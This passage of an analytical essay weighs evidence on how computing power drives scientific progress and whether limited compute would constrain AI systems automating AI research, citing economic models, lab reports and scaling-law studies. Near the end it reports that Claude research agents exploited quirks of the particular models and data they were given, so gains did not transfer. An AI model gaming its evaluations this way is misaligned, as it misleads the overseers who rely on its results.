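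This test is probably too harsh, because programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine, and errors in individual ratings matter more after subtraction. For chess, weather and oil, the true effects probably lie between the estimates in the two columns.

Thompson and colleagues' main evidence that computing power causes better results comes from experiments within the fields. For example, the American weather service can run a forecast program for two hours instead of one to see whether the forecast improves before it asks for a faster computer. Owners also spent far more on machines than they needed to keep performance constant, which suggests that they saw a benefit. This is good evidence that computing improves results, but it doesn't establish what share of the historical gain came from computing. Thompson and colleagues also count the algorithm changes needed to use new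 machines as part of computing's share.

The oil estimate is also weak because it depends on two large trends that nearly cancel, so a small error in one would change the other a lot. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 factors of ten. At 43 percentage points per factor of ten, that growth alone would have raised the success rate by about 230 points, when a rate can't rise by more than 100. In the model, drilling also gets harder, which lowers the rate by 14 points a year, or about 290 points over the same period. The estimate also covers only BP. The researchers had meant to study four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's figures looked unreliable.

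### What AlphaFold did to the protein estimate

The figure of 6.7 points for proteins rests on five systems, including AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. The team went through about 200 papers from the CASP contests and found usable data on computing power for only these five. They had to guess how much the first AlphaFold used, putting it at four times the amount for another program.

Without DeepMind's two entries, three points remain, too few to fit a useful line. AlphaFold 2 also differed from older programs in its entire design and in how it learned from measured structures. The slope of the line through all five points therefore includes the effect of that new design as well as the effect of computing power.

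The study's appendix has a much better experiment. The group behind Rosetta@home, which runs its calculations on tens of thousands of computers around the world, gave one program more and more computing by having it generate more candidate shapes for each protein. Accuracy rose by 0.003 on the hardest proteins for each tenfold increase, and by 0.006 to 0.008 on easier ones. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so these gains are 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. (The appendix's text gives 3–8%, which does not match its own table.)

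On hard proteins, then, ten times as much computing added about 0.3 points when the program stayed the same and 6.7 points when the program could change too. At the fixed program's rate, gaining 6.7 points would take about 10²² times as much computing. Rosetta could not have matched AlphaFold 2 by running for longer, although AlphaFold 2 did need a lot of computing by the standards of its field.

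### Algorithms and hardware on the same problem

Running a new chess program on an old computer helps separate the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern program on an ordinary 100-megahertz PC from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with 480 specialised processors. In their own regression, however, everything other than computing, including algorithms, accounts for only 12% of the variation in chess performance. Both results can be right, because programs and computers improved together and the regression attributed the gains from both to computing. But the PC test doesn't fully separate software from hardware either, since developers tuned modern programs by playing huge numbers of test games on fast computers.

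The best-known figures for another problem come from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by President Obama's science advisers. It describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This is only one example, though, and people tend to repeat it because the result is so striking.

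*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, compared how much hardware and algorithms had each improved SAT solvers. These programs decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, a task used in checking chip designs. The team ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

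The widest survey is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, which covers 113 families of algorithms. About half had improved little or not at all since their early versions, while 14% had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. The survey compares the number of steps each algorithm needs in theory, so it misses improvements from careful programming.

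Algorithms with a lower scaling exponent give larger speedups on larger problems, as with Alder and Wainwright's cells. Sorting n items takes about n² steps with a simple method and n log₂ n with a good one, so the good one is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. People use faster machines to attack larger problems, so better hardware makes good algorithms more valuable. As in the lattice QCD tests, there is often no single correct way to divide the total gain between hardware and algorithms.

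Some fields have had no large algorithmic gains, and researchers can't buy such gains the way they buy computers. The survey's averages are therefore a poor guide to what any particular field should expect.

### Universities with supercomputers

Other studies look at institutions instead of problems. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010) compared about 200 American institutions, roughly half of which had appeared on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest computers published twice a year since 1993. It related each institution's standing on the list to its research grants and publications.

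Their main equation for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), in millions of dollars and leaving out the other terms, is

funding this year = 2.42 a₀ − 1.28 a₁ − 3.12 a₂

Here a₀ is the university's Top500 score this year, and a₁ and a₂ are its scores one and two years ago. One more point this year goes with $2.4 million more funding in the same year, relative to the university's own average. Last year's score has no statistically significant effect on funding, and the score from two years ago has a negative effect. For publications, one more point goes with about 60 more papers for this year's score, 13 more for last year's, and 63 fewer for the score from two years ago.

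The study describes a point both as an appearance on the list and as a step in ranking. The first reading makes more sense, because a version of the analysis based only on whether a university is on the list gives a similar figure, $3.0 million.

Apon and colleagues conclude that universities should keep investing because the benefit of each machine fades quickly. But their equation doesn't support this for funding. If a university raises its score by one point and keeps it there, all three terms apply, and their sum (2.42 − 1.28 − 3.12) is about −2. Taken literally, the university would lose about $2 million a year in grants, though the uncertainties are large enough that the true sum could well be zero. For publications, the sum is about +10 papers a year.

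The study also finds a larger effect on papers in a new computer's first year than in its second or third. This is odd, because researchers need time to run their calculations, write them up and get through peer review. A plausible explanation is that universities buy big computers when they are already doing well. An NSF grant may even have paid for the machine.

An instrumental variable, which shifts the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way, can sometimes separate cause from effect. The study used undergraduate enrolment as an instrument for publications in the funding equation and for funding in the publications equation, but it had no instrument for the supercomputer. Enrolment is a doubtful choice anyway, because universities with more students also employ more professors, who write papers and win grants. The whole funding equation explains less than 2% of the year-to-year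 variation in funding within universities.

A later study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014), measured the efficiency of university departments, meaning how much research they produced for their resources. Having a local supercomputer was associated with higher efficiency in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. Results for biology were mixed. The chemistry and physics results fit the idea that computing helps where simulation is common, but the history result doesn't, since few historians used supercomputers. It suggests that universities with supercomputers had other advantages, or that history came out positive by chance, as one of eight fields tested.

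The Top500 method has since become much less useful. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) counted only 15 systems on the November 2024 list that American universities had paid for and owned. Even the slowest machine on the list cost about $5 million.

### Adding the staff who run the machines

Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, replaced the list with internal records from five large American research universities, covering 8 to 25 years at each. They counted both computing capacity and the pay of the staff who run it. An extra 100 trillion FLOP per second was associated with about 20 more papers and $3 million more research spending a year. An extra $100,000 in staff pay was associated with about 137 more papers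 and $14.5 million more research spending a year.

Including staff is an improvement, and their pay explained more of the differences in output than the machines did. But the coefficients can't be causal effects. Three of Nvidia's B200 chips have more than 100 trillion FLOP per second of double-precision speed, and nobody expects three chips to produce 20 papers a year. The figure for staff has the same problem. In a separate survey of 28 universities, Smith and colleagues found that pay for computing staff averaged 0.29% of research spending, so $100,000 of it corresponds to about $34 million of research. Large universities spend more on both, so they would show this pattern even if computing staff had no influence on research.

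Capacity at the five universities also grew by 41% a year while research grew, so the two may again appear related only because both were rising. Counting research spending as output also makes an expensive project look more productive than a cheap one with the same result.

University computing centres can also justify their budgets by comparing their costs with the market price of the same services. By this measure, XSEDE, a national programme that gave American researchers access to supercomputers, delivered services worth two to three times what they cost. Snapp-Childs and colleagues, several of whom ran or worked on XSEDE, recommend the method. It can show that a university got its computing at a good price, but not whether the computing led to discoveries.

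### Before-and-after comparisons

China's national supercomputing centres provide something closer to an experiment. Since 2009 the government has approved centres in Tianjin, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Changsha and several other cities. Economists can compare the change in scientific papers per resident in those cities with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. If papers per resident rose by 50% in cities with a centre and by 30% in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the centres, papers per resident would have grown by the same percentage in both groups.

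An analysis of 283 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2020 found that supercomputing centres had a positive effect on research output. Cities with and without centres followed similar trends before 2009. A gap opened in the second year after 2009 and then widened. The effect was smaller in cities where mathematics, a field that uses supercomputers less, made up a larger share of publications. These patterns are what one would expect if the centres increased output.

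Other results from the same data give some reason to doubt the estimate. When the analysis estimated the effect for each city separately, only Shenzhen and Guangzhou showed a clear gain. Shenzhen founded new research universities in the 2010s, which would have raised its output even without a supercomputer. The government chose which cities got centres, and attempts to correct for this gave estimates two to eight times the original. One instrument used in these attempts was the number of telephones per person in 1984, which could be related to later research in many ways. Cities that received a centre also gained more public research money and scientific staff, so the estimate measures the combined effect of all three.

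Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026) make a similar comparison of universities in *Powering Innovation*. They found that access to a high-performance computing platform was associated with a significant rise in a university's research efficiency, though the effect varied by region, ranking and type of university. One reason they give for the rise is that the platforms attract top researchers. That benefits the university, but if those researchers would have done similar work elsewhere, science as a whole gains much less than the estimate suggests.

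### Novelty and citations

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) looks for breakthroughs rather than volume in the records of more than five million papers from 2000 to 2024. It identifies AI papers by keywords and supercomputer use by the acknowledgements, where researchers usually thank the computing centre. About 25,000 papers used both AI and a supercomputer.

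By definition, 1% of the papers in a field and year are in the top 1% for citations. In biochemistry and genetics, 5% of the papers that combined AI with supercomputing reached that level, and in most other fields the share was above 2%. The study also looked for novelty, which it defined as introducing a new term that at least five later papers used within five years. After adjusting for the authors' earlier citations, their institutions and other factors, it estimated these probabilities:

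| Paper used | Chance of introducing a new term |
|---|---|
| Neither | about 5% |
| AI or supercomputing, but not both | 7–8% |
| Both | 16% |

If the two tools' separate gains of two or three points only added up, the last figure would be 9–11% rather than 16%. That 16% is about three times the baseline but only about one and a half times the additive figure, so the paper's phrase "a three-fold increase beyond additive expectations" overstates the gap. The gap is still substantial, and it remained when the team used other measures of novelty and narrower lists of AI keywords.

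Bianchini and colleagues warn that their data can't establish causation, because more capable researchers and elite institutions may have adopted these tools first. They also caution that the group using both is small, so its estimate is less precise. Their search of acknowledgements found only 62–70% of the papers that had used a supercomputer, though the papers it missed looked similar to those it found.

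The probabilities are also weak evidence about ordinary research, because they come from about 280,000 papers that were already among the most cited. And the measure of novelty may favour people who build tools. A team that trains a large model usually gives it a name, which counts as a new term if others use the model, while a chemist who uses a supercomputer to settle an old question about a known molecule has no reason to coin a term.

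### What papers and citations leave out

Citation ranks can't show whether science as a whole got faster. If every field made discoveries twice as quickly, 1% of its papers would still be in the top 1%. The before-and-after studies have a similar limitation, because they subtract any gain that also reached cities or universities without their own supercomputer. Researchers can often use a supercomputer remotely, so that shared gain could be large.

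Papers also vary in how much discovery they contain. One article on GNoME reported 2.2 million candidate crystals, while several groups of lattice physicists worked for years and wrote many papers to agree on one number for the muon. Researchers can also split a project into more papers when their careers depend on how many they publish. Faster computers may help them do this by making it easy to run small variations on an old calculation.

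Paper and citation counts also don't show which results hold up. The A-Lab's original report and the reanalysis that disputed it each count as one paper, and critics who cite the original report raise its citation count.

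## Whether computing power limits a fully digital AI research loop

Thompson and colleagues' formula assumes that enough computing power could make up for a shortage of staff. AI laboratories face the reverse question of whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so a laboratory may soon have far more researchers, counting AI systems, than it could ever hire, but it cannot add chips nearly as fast. If the extra researchers can easily substitute for computing power, progress could keep accelerating on the chips the laboratory already has. Otherwise, computing power will limit research, and the extra researchers will mostly wait for experiments to finish.

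### Where the loop uses computing power

In the AI research loop, a researcher (human or AI) proposes a change, such as a new network design, runs an experiment, judges the result and builds on it. Researchers first test most ideas on models much smaller than the product. If each small trial uses a thousandth of the computing needed for the largest training run, a thousand trials use as much computing as that one run. Promising ideas then need larger confirming runs, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. A confirming run that uses a tenth of the largest run's computing uses as much as a hundred small trials.

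AI systems that do research also need chips to think and write code, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips must take some from experiments to run more of these systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. AI systems doing research probably used little computing at first, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By October, the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of computing for AI coding a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

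### The CES formula and its ceiling

Economists describe how inputs replace each other with a production function called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, a is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. K, L and R are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

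Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches

R_max = (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, a is ½. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited labour can at most double output. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 4, and the ceiling is 2⁴ = 16. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and output has no ceiling at this or any higher elasticity. The table gives output for different amounts of labour.

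| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

The top row again follows Amdahl's law, because at σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which is the speed-up of a project that spends half its time on the stage that gets faster.

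Output in the top and bottom rows differs by little more than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100 with a thousand times the labour. The early stages of automation therefore provide little evidence about which row is right.

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which match the shares of a laboratory's budget if it spends its money efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would give computing power a weight of two thirds, which would lower the ceiling from 16 to 5 at σ = 0.8 and from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5.

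### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek hired people and used chips between 2014 and 2024. If people and chips are easy to swap, a firm should shift strongly towards chips as they get cheaper. For a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible, CES gives

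ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The 27 yearly observations gave σ = 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. On that estimate there is no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so they replaced raw computing power with the number of such experiments a firm can run. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with people. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of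 zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The low estimate deserves little weight because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They guessed, from a report on OpenAI in 2024, that every firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The later estimate of 90% and 10% for the same company and year implies nine times as much. Holding the ratio constant also means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The size of the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong.

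The high estimate uses better data, but its premise that firms bought more chips because chips got cheaper is doubtful. They may have bought more mainly because larger models worked better.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, better software alone can produce runaway growth only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause runaway growth, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether AI labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied that question in 2024 and found runaway growth possible, though their evidence was mixed.

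### Whether the limit binds early or late

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued that computing power would become the bottleneck early. They cited economists' estimate that the elasticity of substitution between workers and capital in American factories is 0.7. If research labor and computing power are given equal weights, that elasticity limits research to about five times today's pace, however much labor is added, unless computing power also grows. Epoch concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before it had made AI ten times more efficient.

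Tom Davidson answers this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a thousandfold or millionfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers of the same kind, whereas AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times faster.

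Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the largest scale count. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over a decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

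Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could stop failing experiments early, design better ones and tune every part of the software, which he thinks would make progress at least ten times faster. He settles on an elasticity (σ) between about 0.83 and 1, which allows a speed-up of 32 times or more. Limited computing power would then do little to slow the early stages but could matter a great deal later. Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computing within a year. He calls the work a rough research note. His preferred range for σ comes from judgment, and Epoch's figure of 0.7 isn't a measurement of AI research either.

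### Gains that appear only at large scale

Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach the same language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, according to one widely used estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main improvements. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, still gave a total of less than a factor of 100.

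Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help large models much more than small ones. Around 2017 developers began to replace the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. In Gundlach's experiments a transformer needed about 8 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If that trend holds up to the computing used to train a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that of the largest models, the transformer's advantage grows to a factor of 352. Better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms.

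The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But when they varied the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

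If they are right, small trials can miss the most valuable ideas. For example, developers at first balanced model size and data using a rule that gave too little weight to data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models it was based on. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but few chips could repeat that kind of mistake many times.

The finding also weakens Davidson's point that algorithms kept improving while large experiments became scarcer. Some of that measured improvement may have come from using the same transformer in ever larger training runs, without any new ideas.

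Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability unless T also rises. But they point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were planning for ever more computing power. With a fixed number of chips, developers would have had reason to look for different algorithms.

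### How results improve the researcher

Chip designers have long used each generation of chips to design the next. The feedback in AI research is more direct because an AI model can do the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. The figure was 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

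Whether this feedback can sustain an acceleration without more chips or people depends on three numbers multiplied together:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham's team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled every year. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, so for the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

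To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. At this rate, one extra point leads to algorithms that add about 0.6 of a point, which lead to another 0.35, and so on. The gains keep shrinking, and the total, including the original point, is a little under two and a half points.

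But the margin below the threshold is thin. The return of 1 assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while a newer estimate, also listed by Cunningham and colleagues, is ten times. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. However, the 9% may be too high, because engineers probably overstate how much AI helps them. A twofold gain in productivity, at the top of the range in another survey, comes to only 4% per point. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that the feedback is already strong enough, though Cunningham's team thinks it is not.

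The feedback may also be strong for some parts of AI research and weak for others. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI researchers can at most double its speed. Once they have improved everything that is easy to measure, the parts they can't improve limit further progress, which slows after an initial spurt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows for AI that gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at less well-defined work.

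Even strong feedback from AI into AI research can take a while to show, because a laboratory has to finish training a model and put it to work before the model can help build the next one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity.

### How much AI research has sped up

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction, but none was at AL5.

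Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then investigated how staff did each task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. The index therefore relies on Claude's ratings of its own contribution, and it measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% of tasks led by Claude took 26% of the time and AI made them instant, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of it.

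Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed, met when AI accelerates research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In an August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) describes the result, published in November. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that a few days before the result was published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

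The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence for it is private. METR used scores from three unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a faster trend. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version, shortly before selling shares to the public.

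METR ruled out the view, held by some sceptics, that Anthropic's growing spending on chips explains the faster progress. Scores on the Epoch index rise steadily when computing power grows by the same factor each year, so computing power can explain a faster rise only if its own growth rate went up. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for the argument over computing power, because Anthropic removed it from the public report.

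Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the pace of research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that AI's help doesn't directly give a laboratory more chips or data, and that faster thinking at Los Alamos would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. By Cunningham's figures, the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and their product drives capability. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to grow roughly 40-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

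If computing power for experiments had only kept to its earlier trend, the CES formula with equal weights implies that, to achieve this, the laboratory would need at least 11 times the research labour at an elasticity of 1, about 20 times at 0.8 and about 50 times at 0.7. At 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against a very tight limit. At the bottom of METR's range, however, algorithms need to improve only 1.7 times as fast, which is possible even at an elasticity of 0.5.

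OpenAI's figures suggest a more modest effect. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 35% for launching them. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. If a team's output falls by no more than 30% when it loses 30% of its computing power, that answer implies that researchers think the agents raise output to at most about 1.4 times what it would be without them. This estimate rests only on a survey, but it is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

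### The comparison with lattice QCD

The history of lattice QCD gives some support to the view that researchers will find ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms got physicists past the "Berlin Wall", the steep rise in computing needed to simulate light quarks, far sooner than faster machines alone would have. On one planned computer, new methods cut the estimated running time 48-fold. Those methods helped most with the hardest calculations, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale.

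A faster lattice algorithm lets physicists calculate a hadron's mass sooner, but it doesn't help them invent the next algorithm. A better AI model can help researchers develop its successor, so one gain may speed up the next. If AI research has an elasticity near 1, this feedback could produce in months the kind of algorithmic progress that took lattice physicists years.

AI laboratories have also had far more new computing power than lattice physicists. At the measured rate, a single chip takes about 15 years to become 64 times faster at the central lattice routine. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in about three and a half years. AI capacity grows faster largely because companies keep buying more chips, whereas lattice physicists mostly had to share public machines.

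AI computing has grown so rapidly over the past decade that no leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed number of chips. This makes it hard to learn from that period what researchers could do under such a limit. They may find out if public opposition or a shortage of money or electricity slows data centre construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

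## How AI research checks its results

A laboratory with plenty of chips and AI researchers still has to find out which changes improve its models. Makers of climate models, aircraft and nuclear weapons struggle with this step because they can rarely compare a simulation with the real system under the conditions that matter most.

There is a good argument that AI research avoids the problem of inaccurate simulations, because an AI experiment, like a match between two chess programs, tests the real object. Researchers can also copy the model exactly, rerun it as often as they like and record every number inside it, which aircraft engineers cannot do with the air around a wing.

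The argument holds for the experiment but not for the conclusions people draw from it. Developers want models that are useful and safe, and they judge this by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. They also try most ideas on small models, hoping the results carry over to large ones. Even if the computer makes no mistakes, a benchmark can be a poor guide to usefulness, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. More computing power helps with the problem of scale by allowing larger trials, but it doesn't make benchmarks better measures of usefulness.

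### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers judge the training of a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. To forecast the loss of a large run, they fit a curve to the losses of small ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing used for training, b is a negative exponent and c is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used.

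Suppose that three small runs, each using ten times as much computing as the one before, end with losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If the pattern continues, the loss approaches c = 2, and a run with 10,000 times the computing of the third will end at 2 + 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or about 2.26. But if the second run had ended at 2.81, the same method would predict 2.12. Three runs are far too few for a reliable prediction, so developers fit the curve to many.

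The method has worked well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing and reported that it was highly accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, went further and registered its forecast in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the project's largest run and took 1/300 of the run's computing. The method has also worked for models in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to 136 combinations of model size and computing, then predicted five larger runs to within 1%.

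A forecast with a 1% error may be excellent for planning a run but too rough for choosing between two similar designs. In the example above, lowering the final loss by 1% would take about 2.5 times as much computing, and lowering it by 0.2% would take about 1.2 times as much.

A well-known failure is an early rule for scaling language models, based partly on small models, that gave too little weight to data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.71 power of computing. With 100 times the computing, a developer following this rule would make the model 26 times larger but train it on only about four times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly ten times each. Kaplan's group had warned that two of its equations contradicted each other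 far beyond the sizes it had tested. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found such estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they come from small models.

More recently, a method that AI agents found using small models failed to clearly improve a commercial one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine Claude agents to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using models with only 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When Wen's team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the commercial model, the improvement was half a point,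 which was within the noise.

Anthropic cautions in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that this test covered a single idea with a simple way of scoring, so the failure may not be fundamental. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, and they suspect that they failed to bring out the large model's knowledge. Still, the score of the agents' best method also fell to 0.47 when the team moved it from chat to code, and Anthropic concludes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

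Developers rarely learn how often small trials mislead them. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that they usually train a large model only on the option that won the small trial, and take a good result as proof that they chose well. A laboratory that wrongly drops an idea after a small trial may therefore never discover the mistake.

### Two coding benchmarks that failed

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. Its 500 problems came from public software projects. The model received a description of a fault and the existing code, and had to write a fix that passed hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI paid engineers to check the problems, with three reviewing each one.

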